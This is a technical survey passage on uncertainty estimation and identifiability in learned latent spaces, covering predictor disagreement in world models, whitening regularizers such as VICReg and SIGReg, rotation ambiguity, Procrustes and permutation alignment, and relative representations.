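If the encoder continues to train alongside a Bayesian head, the uncertainty of the head's weights can be a poor guide to the uncertainty of its predictions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, studied this with networks that predict properties of molecules. Their head has an independent Gaussian for each weight, so the epistemic variance for a latent z is approximately

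z₁²s₁² + z₂²s₂² + … + z_d²s_d²

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of the i-th weight. When they increased the training data from 1% to 20% of the full set, the average sᵢ rose from 0.05 to 0.11, but the predictive uncertainty fell.

The encoder had learned to use the coordinates whose weights were most certain. For example, if s₁ = 0.1 and s₂ = 1, the latent (1, 1) has a variance of 1.01 and the latent (2, 0.1) has a variance of only 0.05. Penalties that disrupted this pattern raised predictive uncertainty and lowered accuracy. The weights had also moved closer to their prior, which has a standard deviation of 1. This resembles the prior conformity that Kobialka and colleagues describe in wide networks.

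Stopping gradients from the predictors to the encoder is a compromise between freezing the encoder and training everything together. The encoder still learns from its own objective, but the predictors' losses don't affect it. Otherwise, training could reduce those losses by making the latents easier to predict, for example by shrinking them, as can happen in a basic JEPA.

In *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) train a simulated driving agent to explore where several predictors of the next latent disagree, as in Plan2Explore. They say they stop gradients so that disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty rather than "representation shaping". The encoder can still drift during training, so the same disagreement score may mean different things at different stages.

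Two other design choices limit the drift. First, the latent consists of 32 categorical variables with 32 classes each, and the predictors output probabilities for them. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, their variance across predictors can't exceed 0.25, and a general rotation would turn them into numbers that aren't valid probabilities. Second, after exploration, Khanzada and Kwon freeze the world model and train only a driving policy and a reward predictor. Their main experiment compared disagreement with two other exploration rewards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of stopping the gradients.

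### Failures that rotation does not cause

The predictors in each of the next two studies share the same latents, so rotation can't explain the failures. These failures show that removing the symmetry is not enough to make disagreement measure error.

Khan and Šiljak tested DINO-WM, a world model that predicts future latents from a frozen image encoder called DINOv2. In the task, Push-T, a simulated arm pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three predictors and measured their disagreement over 200 rollouts (sequences of predictions). To measure error in physical units, they trained a separate network to read the block's position from the latents.

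When the model predicted one step ahead under normal conditions, disagreement was informative about the physical error, with a rank correlation of 0.56, or 0.41 after controlling for how far the block moved. But a planner usually has to predict many steps ahead, feeding each prediction back into the model. The correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15 and to between 0.1 and 0.2 by step 50. Disagreement kept rising along with the error, but it no longer showed which rollouts had gone wrong.

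In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a different failure over long rollouts in recurrent world models of the kind used in the Dreamer agents. They trained five predictors of the next latent with stopped gradients, on four control tasks with five training runs each, and compared 50-step imagined rollouts with simulator runs using the same actions. The error in the robot's body position kept growing, but disagreement among the predictors stayed low in rollouts from familiar states. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but quickly fell to the same low level.

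Berger and colleagues attribute this to attractors, which pull the model's imagined rollouts toward regions of latent space that are common in the training data, whether or not the real robot would go there. The predictors agree in those regions because they were trained on plenty of similar data. The model also overestimated rewards in these rollouts, presumably because the trained agent had spent much of its time in high-reward states.

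The evidence for attractors themselves is weaker because it comes from two-dimensional plots of selected rollouts, and Berger and colleagues call it qualitative. They also chose the unfamiliar starting states because disagreement there was high, so some of the later fall in disagreement could be regression to the mean. Regression to the mean wouldn't explain why the error grew in rollouts from familiar states while disagreement stayed low. Khan and Šiljak saw no sign of attractors in DINO-WM, so the effect may depend on the architecture.

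Disagreement can also fail to reveal errors in one-step-ahead predictions when the environment changes. Khan and Šiljak made the floor slippery partway through each rollout, so the block kept sliding after a push. The physical error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its own. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal rollouts went off in only 2% of slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which has no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its normal level.

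They traced the failure to how the predictors used earlier frames. Each predictor receives three consecutive frames, which is in principle enough to estimate how fast the block is sliding. When the researchers replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes any sign of motion, the prediction error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. Replacing them with frames from a different rollout raised the error by 6% to 65%. The predictors were therefore using the earlier frames, but not to estimate the block's motion.

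The frozen encoder wasn't the main obstacle on the slippery floor. A simple classifier could tell slippery floors from normal ones using the same latents, with a score of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nothing in the training data required the predictors to learn about sliding, because the block moved only while the arm was pushing it. All three had learned to ignore the same evidence, so Khan and Šiljak argue that more diverse starting weights wouldn't make them disagree about it.

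The study covers one task and one world model, and its predictors were trained for about 5% as many steps as the released DINO-WM model. More training might change the absolute level of disagreement. But the released model also ignored the block's motion, so undertraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Comparing each prediction with the frame that followed worked better. On the slippery floor, the prediction error in latent space rose to 2.08 times its normal level. However, this error is available only after the robot has acted.

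## What does regularising the covariance of the latents achieve?

Freezing an encoder settles its latent coordinates by picking one version of the encoder out of many. A milder option is to keep training the encoder but fix the covariance of its latents. Latents are white if they have mean zero and the identity matrix as their covariance. If z is white, then

Cov(Az) = A Cov(z) Aᵀ = AAᵀ

so Az is also white only if AAᵀ = I, which makes A a rotation. Whitening therefore removes the freedom to stretch the latent space but not the freedom to rotate it. For 64 latents, that leaves 2,016 of the 4,096 free parameters.

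Regularising the covariance matters most for a JEPA, where no outside target sets the scale of the latents. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that if an encoder g(x) and a predictor p(z) have zero error, so do the encoder Ag(x) and the predictor Ap(A⁻¹z), for every invertible A. When the error isn't zero, shrinking the latents lowers the loss, which leads to the collapse described earlier. Keeping the latents white prevents them from shrinking, but rotating them still leaves the loss exactly the same.

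### Two regularizers

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, penalize departures from whiteness directly. Their method takes two altered copies, or views, of each image in a batch and computes a d-dimensional vector for each view. With Z and Z′ as the two sets of vectors, it minimizes

loss = 25·s(Z, Z′) + 25·[v(Z) + v(Z′)] + c(Z) + c(Z′)

- Invariance: s is the average of ‖zᵢ − z′ᵢ‖² over the images.
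- Variance: v = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Varⱼ + 0.0001)), where Varⱼ is the variance of coordinate j over the batch.
- Covariance: c = (1/d) Σ Cᵢⱼ², summed over all pairs i ≠ j, where C is the covariance matrix of the batch.

If the encoder maps every image to the same point, s and c are zero but v is 0.99, close to its maximum. If every coordinate is a copy of a single variable with variance 1, v is zero but c is d − 1. The variance term uses the standard deviation because the gradient of the variance shrinks towards zero as the points get closer together, just when a gradient is needed to push them apart.

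VICReg doesn't fully fix the scale of the latents, for two reasons. Its variance term sets only a minimum, so a variance of 4 incurs no penalty from it, although the invariance term pushes the latents to be smaller. More importantly, the loss applies to the output of an "expander", three extra layers that Bardes and colleagues discard after training, so the 2,048-number representation that people then use doesn't have to be white.

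Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, constrain the whole distribution of the latents. They give an example of a distribution shaped like the letter X whose covariance is the identity, so a penalty on the covariance can't detect it. Their regularizer, SIGReg, pushes the latents toward a standard Gaussian instead. It draws a random unit vector a, projects the n latents in the batch onto it, and computes the empirical characteristic function φ(t), which is the average of exp(it·aᵀz). For a standard Gaussian this function would be exp(−t²/2), so the penalty is

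n ∫ |φ(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

where the weight w(t) reduces the influence of large t. SIGReg averages this over many directions, 256 by default in the published code, and draws new ones at every training step. If the projection onto every direction is standard Gaussian, the latents as a whole must be too. If all the latents collapse to zero, φ(t) is 1 for every t, and the penalty is large.

LeJEPA adds SIGReg to an alignment term that pulls the latents of different views together. The method doesn't need a slowly updated copy of the encoder or blocked gradients. The reason to make the variances equal is that we don't know in advance what the latents will be used for. For a linear head fitted by least squares, the total variance of the estimated weights is proportional to the sum of 1/variance over the uncorrelated latent coordinates. For two coordinates, variances of 1 and 1 give a sum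 of 2, while variances of 1.9 and 0.1, with the same total, give 10.5.

### How white are the latents in practice?

In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) found that SIGReg enforces its target only weakly. They built batches of 256 latents with 64 coordinates, confined each batch to a 48-dimensional subspace, and adjusted the latents to minimize SIGReg. The statistical test behind SIGReg accepted all of these batches as standard Gaussian, as well as 90% of the batches confined to 32 dimensions.

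Using more random directions didn't help, but a batch of 1,024 was enough to reveal the 48-dimensional case. If r of the d dimensions carry all the variance, the projected variance differs between directions with a variance of 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)), which is 0.010 for r = 48 and d = 64. With 256 points, sampling noise has a similar variance, 2/256 or 0.008, which hides the collapse. With 1,024 points, this noise falls to 0.002.

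The researchers optimized these batches to pass, so the result shows what can pass SIGReg, not necessarily what training produces. But they also measured the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², of LeJEPA encoders during training, where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The ratio equals d when all the variances are equal, and it stayed far below d throughout training.

Klindt and colleagues, whose theory of LeJEPA we discuss in the next part, found that the ratio also falls below d when the encoder has more latent coordinates than the world has variables, so a weak regularizer may not be the only cause. In either case, we would have to whiten the latents again after training before relying on the derivation above, and this whitening would magnify directions that are mostly noise.

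### When only a rotation is left

The derivation only compares encoders that differ by a linear map, so it doesn't rule out nonlinear distortions. Rotating each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, as in the earlier example, keeps a standard Gaussian exactly Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the alignment term rules out these distortions too.

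In their model of the world, the true latent variables z are d independent standard Gaussians. The second view has latents

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh standard Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between views. We see only the observations, which are an unknown nonlinear function of z. Let h(z) be the learned latent, the result of passing z through that function and then the encoder. The encoder minimizes

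E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², subject to h(z) being standard Gaussian

The theorem is that this loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)d, and that only maps of the form h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, reach this minimum.

Since each learned coordinate has variance 1, the loss equals 2d − 2 Σ E[hᵢ(z)hᵢ(z′)], so minimizing it means making each coordinate as correlated as possible between views. Hermite polynomials split any function of Gaussian variables into uncorrelated linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts. The part of degree k has a correlation of ρᵏ between views, and parts of different degrees don't correlate. If a coordinate has a fraction wₖ of its variance at degree k, its correlation is

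w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

With ρ = 0.9, a linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9, and a purely quadratic one, (z² − 1)/√2, has a correlation of 0.81. A coordinate with 10% of its variance in the quadratic part has a correlation of 0.891. The optimum is therefore linear, and whiteness makes the linear map a rotation. The proof requires only whiteness, not the full Gaussian constraint, so a VICReg-style penalty is enough in principle in this setting.

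The argument depends on every latent having the same correlation ρ between views. Suppose one latent has a correlation of 0.99 and another has 0.9. A quadratic function of the first has a correlation of 0.98, so an encoder whose outputs only have to be white does better by encoding the first latent twice, once linearly and once through the quadratic, and dropping the second. A strict Gaussian constraint forbids this particular solution, because the encoder's second output would be a function of its first.

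The paper also proves a converse for worlds where the latents are independent, both views have the same distribution, and the noise doesn't depend on the state. If every optimal white representation in such a world is linear, the latents must be Gaussian, because the most predictable function of each latent has to be a straight line. In continuous time, this forces the slope of log p(z), where p is the latent's density, to be linear in z, which is true only of a Gaussian. Gaussian latents alone don't guarantee linear representations, though. Klindt and colleagues note that a transition that first flips the sign of z whenever |z| is below 1 preserves the Gaussian distribution but changes which functions are most predictable.

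The converse applies to latents in Euclidean space. In *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) prove that if the latents are uniformly distributed on a sphere and the regularizer's target is the same sphere, the optimum is again a rotation.

Real training only approximates the optimum. Let δ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds the best linear value, and let ε be the distance of the latents' covariance matrix from the identity. Klindt and colleagues prove that for some rotation Q,

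E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², with D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ))

With two latents, ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.14, compared with a total variance of 2. If ρ is 0.99 instead, the same δ and ε give a bound of 1.93, which guarantees almost nothing. The more alike the two views are, the closer training has to get to the optimum for the bound to be useful.

### Tests of the theorem

Klindt and colleagues scrambled simulated Gaussian latents with an invertible network and trained an encoder with a matching architecture to recover them. They compared SIGReg and VICReg with InfoNCE, a contrastive loss that pulls matching views together and pushes other pairs apart. The table gives R², the share of the true latents' variance that a linear map can explain from the learned latents or from the raw observations.

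| True latents | Raw observations | SIGReg | VICReg | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.781 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| 16 | 0.734 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 64 | 0.737 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.648 |
| 2,048 | 0.768 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.727 |
| 4,096 | 0.768 | 0.663 | 0.652 | 0.727 |

With 64 or more latents, InfoNCE did worse than no encoder at all. Klindt and colleagues attribute this to InfoNCE's use of the same distance scale in every dimension. At 4,096 latents, the batch size of 256 was too small for SIGReg and VICReg, and increasing it to 1,024 brought SIGReg's score back to 0.999. When they varied the shape of the latent distribution, all three methods did best with a Gaussian, and VICReg did the worst of the three with heavy tails.

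A harder test used images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the researchers drew the joint angles as the theorem assumes, R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.99. When they used pairs of frames from a trained agent's movements, the joint angles never explained more than half the variance of the learned latents.

These movements break several assumptions, but unequal correlations may explain much of the damage. Between frames two steps apart, the correlation was 0.999 for the first joint and 0.996 for the second. The square of 0.999 is 0.998, so a quadratic function of the first joint is more predictable than the second joint, and the encoder recovered almost nothing about the second joint (R² = 0.01). Between frames 16 steps apart, the square of the first joint's correlation was 0.962, just below the second joint's correlation of 0.963, and R² for the second joint was 0.87.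 The angles weren't Gaussian, so this calculation is only suggestive.

The true latents of natural images are unknown, so Klindt and colleagues instead trained linear classifiers to detect nine annotated factors. The classifiers averaged 67.7% accuracy on LeJEPA's features and 58.9% on those of DINO, an older self-supervised method trained on the same images. On raw pixels they averaged 55.5%. This supports the idea that LeJEPA makes such factors linearly readable, but it doesn't test whether the remaining ambiguity is a rotation.

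A rotation does no harm for some purposes. If h(z) = Qz, the distance between a state and a goal is the same in the learned latents as in the true ones. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner whose cost function doesn't change under rotation finds the same best actions in both spaces, if it has the correct model of how actions change the latents. In their test with 30 pairs of start and goal positions, straight-line plans in the latents of the encoder trained on Gaussian pairs had about the same cost as plans made with the true joint angles. We can't apply a cost on one variable, such as a limit on the first joint, in the learned latents unless we know the rotation.

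### Unequal variances do not fix the axes

Since a round Gaussian looks the same from every angle, we might try to fix the axes by stretching it. Suppose we require the latents to be uncorrelated and to have different variances, which we put in a diagonal matrix Λ. For any rotation Q, the map

A = Λ^(1/2) Q Λ^(−1/2)

gives AΛAᵀ = Λ^(1/2) QQᵀ Λ^(1/2) = Λ, so it preserves the required covariance. If the variances are 4 and 1 and Q is a 90-degree rotation, A sends (a, b) to (−2b, a/2). The new coordinates are uncorrelated and still have variances of 4 and 1, but the two latents have traded places. A network whose next layer can undo any invertible map has exactly as much freedom as before.

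This is the same ambiguity as in factor analysis, where unequal factor variances help only alongside a prior or constraint on the loadings.

What does work is to restrict the next layer as well. Suppose a linear decoder W has orthonormal columns, so WᵀW = I. After the change of coordinates the decoder is WA⁻¹, and its columns are orthonormal only if A is a rotation. A rotation that also satisfies AΛAᵀ = Λ must satisfy AΛ = ΛA. Entry by entry, this is

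Aᵢⱼ(Λⱼ − Λᵢ) = 0

If all the variances differ, every off-diagonal entry of A is zero, and A can only flip signs. Principal component analysis (PCA) fixes its axes this way. The axes are unreliable when two variances are close, because a variance estimated from 1,000 Gaussian samples has a standard error of about 4.5%, which can hide a 2% difference.

### Signals that do fix the axes

A JEPA has no decoder to restrict, but the pairs of views can contain the information needed to identify the latent axes. If the latents have different correlations ρ₁, …, ρ_d between views, the covariance between the two views' learned latents is Q diag(ρ₁, …, ρ_d) Qᵀ, and its eigenvectors give the axes up to order and sign. For example, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.85, a 45-degree rotation gives a covariance of magnitude 0.025 between one coordinate in the first view and the other in the second. Only the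 true axes make this covariance zero. In the setting of Klindt and colleagues, all the correlations are equal, so the matrix is ρI under every rotation and can't identify the axes.

Non-Gaussian latents would also make the axes identifiable, as in independent component analysis. But by the converse above, alignment and whiteness would then no longer guarantee linear recovery. Under these conditions, Gaussian latents are recoverable up to a rotation, but their Gaussianity also prevents us from identifying that rotation.

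We can narrow down the remaining rotations, but only if we know the shape of the latent space before training. Nicollier and colleagues find that the only rotations left are then those that map the latent space onto itself. For example, we can represent an arm with two joints by a point on a circle for each joint, which takes four coordinates. General rotations in four dimensions have six free parameters. Those that preserve a pair of equal circles can only turn or reflect each circle and swap the two, so they have two free parameters and never mix the joints.

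In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) look for the axes in how the observations depend on the latents. They define a latent's footprint as the set of observed variables it affects, and assume that no two latents have the same footprint. Suppose an object's position affects sensors 1 and 2, while the lighting affects sensors 1, 2 and 3, so there are five links between latents and sensors. After a 45-degree rotation, each new latent mixes position and lighting and affects all three sensors, giving six links. The true axes have the fewest links, even though the lighting's footprint contains the position's.

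The method also assumes that the latents' effects on each sensor vary in different ways from state to state, so that they can't cancel. If position and lighting both raised sensor 1 at the same constant rate, their difference would have no effect on it, and the rotation would remove a link. A sensor that responds linearly to two latents always violates this assumption. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under both assumptions, minimizing the number of links recovers every latent up to order and sign if the encoder has already recovered the latents up to a rotation.

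In practice, they whiten and freeze the latents, then estimate local derivatives at many points by regressing the observations on the latents among each point's nearest neighbors. The number of links isn't differentiable, so they instead choose the rotation that minimizes the sum of the absolute derivatives. A sensor with derivatives (2, 0) contributes 2 to this sum, or 2.83 after a 45-degree rotation.

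In simulations, DSReg recovered the latents almost perfectly whenever their footprints differed, even by one observed variable. When two latents had identical footprints, it found the plane containing them but not the axes within it. On encoders trained from images, DSReg did as well as a rotation fitted with the true latents, whereas PCA and independent component analysis left the latents mixed. All the benchmarks were simulated or rendered.

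Real images may not satisfy the footprint assumption. If an object can appear anywhere in a picture, its color and position can both affect every pixel, so they have the same footprint and the theorem doesn't apply. The practical method might still separate color from position because it uses local derivatives.

Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SplitJEPA*, aim only to separate the latents that stay the same across certain matched observations, such as the position of a cube, from those that vary, such as the lighting. They start from a representation that is correct up to a rotation and require the first block of learned coordinates to be equal within each matched pair. If A₁₂ is the part of the rotation that mixes the varying latents into that block, then the block differs within a pair by A₁₂ times the change in those latents. When the changes across all pairs span every direction, A₁₂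 must be zero. Because the whole matrix is a rotation, the part that mixes the unchanging latents into the other coordinates must then be zero too.

This leaves a separate rotation within each block. For 64 latents split into two blocks of 32, the number of free parameters falls from 2,016 to 992. If the first block agrees only approximately, with a mean squared difference of ε, the leak is at most √(ε/μ), where μ is the mean squared change in the direction that varies least. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 if μ is 1, and 1 if μ is 0.01. If the camera angle and the lighting always change together in a fixed ratio, μ is zero, and the method can mistake some combination of the two for a stable feature. Hua and colleagues report that experiments on synthetic systems and robot manipulation support the theory.

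DSReg and SplitJEPA both start from Klindt and colleagues' guarantee, so they depend on its assumptions about the world as well as their own.

### Which uncertainty estimates need the axes?

Uncertainty estimates differ in how much of the latent space we have to pin down before they mean anything:

| Estimate | What we have to fix |
|---|---|
| Variance of an output across complete networks | Nothing |
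| Variance of a prediction from a Bayesian last layer | Scale |
| Length of a latent, or distance between two | Scale |
| Disagreement between predictors that share an encoder | Scale |
| Total variance of a block of latents | Scale and the division into blocks |
| Variance of one latent coordinate | Scale and axes |
| Variance of latents across separately trained encoders | Scale and axes, matched across all the encoders |

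Whitening makes the Bayesian last layer especially simple. With n white training latents, ΦᵀΦ is n times the identity, so the formula for the epistemic variance becomes

v(x) = ‖φ(x)‖² / (λ + n/σ²)

The weights of the head are then independent under the posterior, whichever axes we use, so a mean-field Gaussian is exact for this model.

But the formula now ranks inputs only by the length of their latents, and Das and Chaudhari's results suggest that this ranking can be backwards. They show that if all views of an image have latents of the same length, the image's contribution to the alignment loss is proportional to that length squared times the disagreement between the latents' directions. Suppose two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4, and the available lengths are 8 and 4. If the first image gets the longer latents, the loss is proportional to 64·0.1 + 16·0.4 = 12.8, compared with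 27.2 if the second image does. Training therefore gives shorter latents to ambiguous images.

Das and Chaudhari use the length of a latent as a confidence score. They trained an encoder with their own regularizer, PolarReg, which controls the lengths and directions of the latents but lets the two depend on each other. A linear classifier labelled 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and 91.8% of the tenth with the longest latents. Short latents also distinguished galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans from ordinary photographs, with scores of 0.80 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, but they didn't reveal mild blur.

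If PolarReg meets its targets, its latents are approximately white, so the last-layer formula would give the lowest variance to the images that are most ambiguous or unfamiliar to the encoder. Fixing the scale makes that variance well defined without making it a good predictor of error.

Whitening doesn't reduce the spurious spread across an ensemble of separately trained encoders, because random rotations still produce it. Removing every ambiguity except sign flips isn't enough either. If each coordinate's sign is random in each encoder, the product of the same coordinate from two encoders still averages to zero, so the expected spread doesn't change.

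## Can solutions be aligned after training, or the weights bypassed?

Even under strong constraints, the latents from different training runs differ by a rotation or sign flips. But if we run the same inputs through two trained encoders, we get pairs of latents that should correspond, and we can use these pairs to estimate the rotation or flips and undo them.

### Finding the best rotation

The usual method is Procrustes alignment, whose general solution Peter Schönemann published in 1966. Put the latents of n inputs from one encoder into the rows of a matrix X, put the other encoder's latents of the same inputs into the rows of Y, and subtract the mean latent from each. We want the rotation Q that minimizes

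‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY)

Only the last term depends on Q. The singular value decomposition factors XᵀY into USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with no negative entries. Then

tr(QᵀXᵀY) = tr(S·VᵀQᵀU)

The product VᵀQᵀU is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1. The trace is therefore largest when this product is the identity, which gives

Q = UVᵀ

Suppose two encoders produce these latents for four inputs:

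| Input | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder A after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−3, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |

Here XᵀY has rows (0, 8) and (−6, 0). We can take U to be the identity, S to have diagonal entries 8 and 6, and Vᵀ to have rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The best rotation is therefore a 90-degree turn, which takes (a, b) to (−b, a). It lowers the mean squared distance between partners from 9 to 2. The remaining distance comes from inputs 3 and 4, which encoder B places three times as far from the center as encoder A does.

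If we allowed any linear map, we could remove this difference too by tripling one coordinate. That would be appropriate if the next layer can undo the stretch, but not if the distances between latents matter. Kucukahmetler, Hemmann and colleagues (*Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters*, 2026) point out that Procrustes alignment assumes the two spaces differ by a map that nearly preserves distances, and often needs careful pairing.

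The rotation can also fit noise, because in 512 dimensions it has 130,816 free parameters. For two unrelated sets of 100 random Gaussian latents, some rotation carries one set almost onto the other, because the vectors in each set are nearly perpendicular and similar in length. This rotation reduces the mean squared distance between paired latents by about 95%. With 10,000 pairs, the reduction is still about 19%. Estimating Q on one set of inputs and measuring disagreement on another is safer, because unrelated latents would show no improvement on the second set.

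### Usable averages of factor loadings

Each row of a loading matrix belongs to a particular measurement, so the rows of different posterior draws are already matched. In the school-test example, the verbal loadings were (1, 0) before a 45-degree rotation and (0.71, −0.71) after it. Averaging these gives (0.85, −0.35), which would make the covariance between two verbal tests 0.85 instead of 1. Averaging many draws at random angles would bring the covariance to zero. Aligning the draws before averaging them preserves the size of the loadings.

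We could rotate every draw onto a reference draw with the Procrustes formula. Poworoznek and colleagues instead propose MatchAlign, which also picks axes that are easy to interpret:

1. Rotate each draw with Varimax, a method from 1958 that looks for axes on which each factor has some large loadings and many near zero. In the 45-degree version every squared loading is 0.5, and Varimax turns the axes until the squared loadings are 1 and 0.
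2. Choose one draw as the reference, or pivot. MatchAlign takes the draw with the median condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest.
3. Go through the columns of every other draw, starting with the longest. Compare each column with the pivot's unused columns and their negatives, and give it the position and sign of the closest one.

Varimax leaves the order and signs of the factors undetermined, so 25 factors have about 5 × 10³² possible arrangements. The matching step needs at most 1,275 comparisons per draw. It doesn't always find the best overall arrangement, because it never revises an earlier match.

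Poworoznek and colleagues compared MatchAlign with three versions of Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras's algorithm. On simulated data, MatchAlign was about ten times faster than the fastest version with 5 or 10 factors and about a hundred times faster with 25 or 50. To measure accuracy, they computed LLᵀ from the averaged loadings and compared it with the average of LLᵀ over the draws. MatchAlign had a smaller discrepancy than the fastest version in seven of eight settings, but a larger one than a slower hybrid version in seven of eight.

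Better alignment improves the score on this measure, but so does overfitting. The loadings are uncertain, so some discrepancy should remain even after perfect alignment, and a method that removed part of that uncertainty by rotation would get a better score.

Poworoznek and colleagues also applied the method to measurements of 107 chemicals in 4,468 people, using 25 factors. Alignment took about 16 seconds, and the fastest competing version had a discrepancy about 20 times larger. Alignment does not change the estimated covariance of the data. In *Identifiable and interpretable nonparametric factor analysis*, Xu, Winter and colleagues (2025) note that anyone who only wants to estimate the data's density or generate new data can skip aligning the draws from the paper's model.

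### Matching hidden units

With an activation function between layers, we can usually permute the hidden units without changing the network's output, but not rotate them. So to align two networks, we have to find which of their units correspond. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa popularized this idea in *Git Re-Basin* (2023).

Suppose one network has two hidden units with incoming weights (3, 0) and (0, 1), and another has two with incoming weights (0, 1.1) and (2.9, 0). If we pair the units in the order given, the inner products of their weight vectors add up to 0. If we swap the second network's units, they add up to 9.8, so the swapped order is the better match. Averaging the networks after the swap gives units with weights (2.95, 0) and (0, 1.05). Averaging them without the swap gives two nearly identical units, (1.5, 0.55) and (1.45, 0.5).

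For a single layer, finding the best order of the units is an assignment problem, which computers can solve quickly even for hundreds of units. In a deep network, reordering one layer also changes the incoming weights of the next, so the algorithm goes through the layers repeatedly until no reordering helps. Another version matches units by their activations on data.

Xiao, Liu and Bamler (2024), in *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry*, used matching to summarize posterior samples. They trained networks with 512 hidden units on MNIST digits, drew 1,000 samples with HMC, and also trained an ensemble of five. They then replaced each collection with an independent Gaussian for every weight, using the weight's mean and standard deviation across the networks. The table shows test accuracy:

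| | HMC | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| Gaussian, without matching | 11.1% | 52.3% |
| Gaussian, after matching | 82.3% | 97.7% |
| Mean weights only, without matching | 28.1% | 86.4% |
| Mean weights only, after matching | 92.3% | 98.0% |

Matching helped in every case, but the summary of the HMC samples was still much worse than the samples themselves. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the matching algorithm works poorly when the networks have different losses, as HMC samples do. The summary could also be worse because matching can't align solutions that split a computation among surplus units in different proportions, or because independent Gaussians ignore correlations between weights that may keep the function stable.

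The aligned standard deviations were still useful for deciding which weights to remove. When Xiao and colleagues took the mean weights from the ensemble and removed those with the largest standard deviations under HMC, the network kept more of its accuracy than when they used either method alone. Under HMC, many weights had a standard deviation close to the prior's value of 1 both before and after matching, and the researchers interpret these weights as unnecessary.

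### Similar means can hide different predictions

A good match between average weights doesn't guarantee a good match between posteriors. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, trained pairs of mean-field posteriors for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and moved in a straight line from one to the other, so that at the midpoint each weight has the average of the two means and the average of the two standard deviations. They didn't match the hidden units first, because earlier work had found that very wide networks can be averaged without matching.

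This held for the mean weights, whose loss at the midpoint came closer to the loss at the ends as the networks got wider. But predictions averaged over sampled weights stayed poor at the midpoint. In networks 32 times the standard width, sampling the weights instead of using their means lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points more at the midpoint than at the ends.

They explain this by comparing each layer's output with the noise from sampling. Suppose a layer has weight matrices A and B in the two networks, with typical inputs a and b. In very wide networks, A gives almost no output for b, and B almost none for a. At the midpoint the matrix is (A + B)/2 and the input is proportional to a + b, so the output is roughly proportional to (Aa + Bb)/2. If a and b are perpendicular and equally long, and Aa and Bb are too, the ratio of squared output length to squared input length is a quarter of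 what it was in either network. The weights are as noisy as before, so the noise is four times larger relative to the signal, in squared terms. The measured median of this factor was 3.9 in networks 16 times the standard width and 3.8 in those 32 times the width.

Halving the standard deviations at the midpoint should correct this, and applying a smooth version of the correction along the whole path removed most of the extra loss. Ryum and Kang also cite a 2023 study by Rossi, Singh and Hannagan, who found almost no extra loss when they matched the hidden units first. Matching makes the two networks' inputs to the layer similar, which keeps A's output strong at the midpoint.

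The standard deviations in these experiments contained little information about the data. In two control runs, training with only the divergence from the prior gave almost exactly the same values. Posteriors with more varied standard deviations might behave differently.

### Coordinates that rotation can't change

Instead of estimating a rotation, we can describe each latent in a way that rotation doesn't affect. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2023), choose a set of inputs called anchors and replace each latent z with its cosine similarities to the anchors' latents:

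r(x) = (cos(z, a₁), cos(z, a₂), …, cos(z, a_K))

Every encoder processes the same anchor inputs, so the k-th number has the same meaning in all of them. Suppose an input has the latent (3, 1) and the two anchors have the latents (0, 2) and (1, 1):

| Change to the latent space | Similarity to anchor 1 | Similarity to anchor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Rotate by any angle | 0.32 | 0.89 |
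| Double both coordinates | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Double only the first coordinate | 0.16 | 0.96 |

Stretching the coordinates by different amounts still changes the cosine similarities. In *Relative Representations*, García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024) add a normalization step that removes this effect. Shifting all the latents by the same amount also changes the similarities, so researchers often subtract the mean first.

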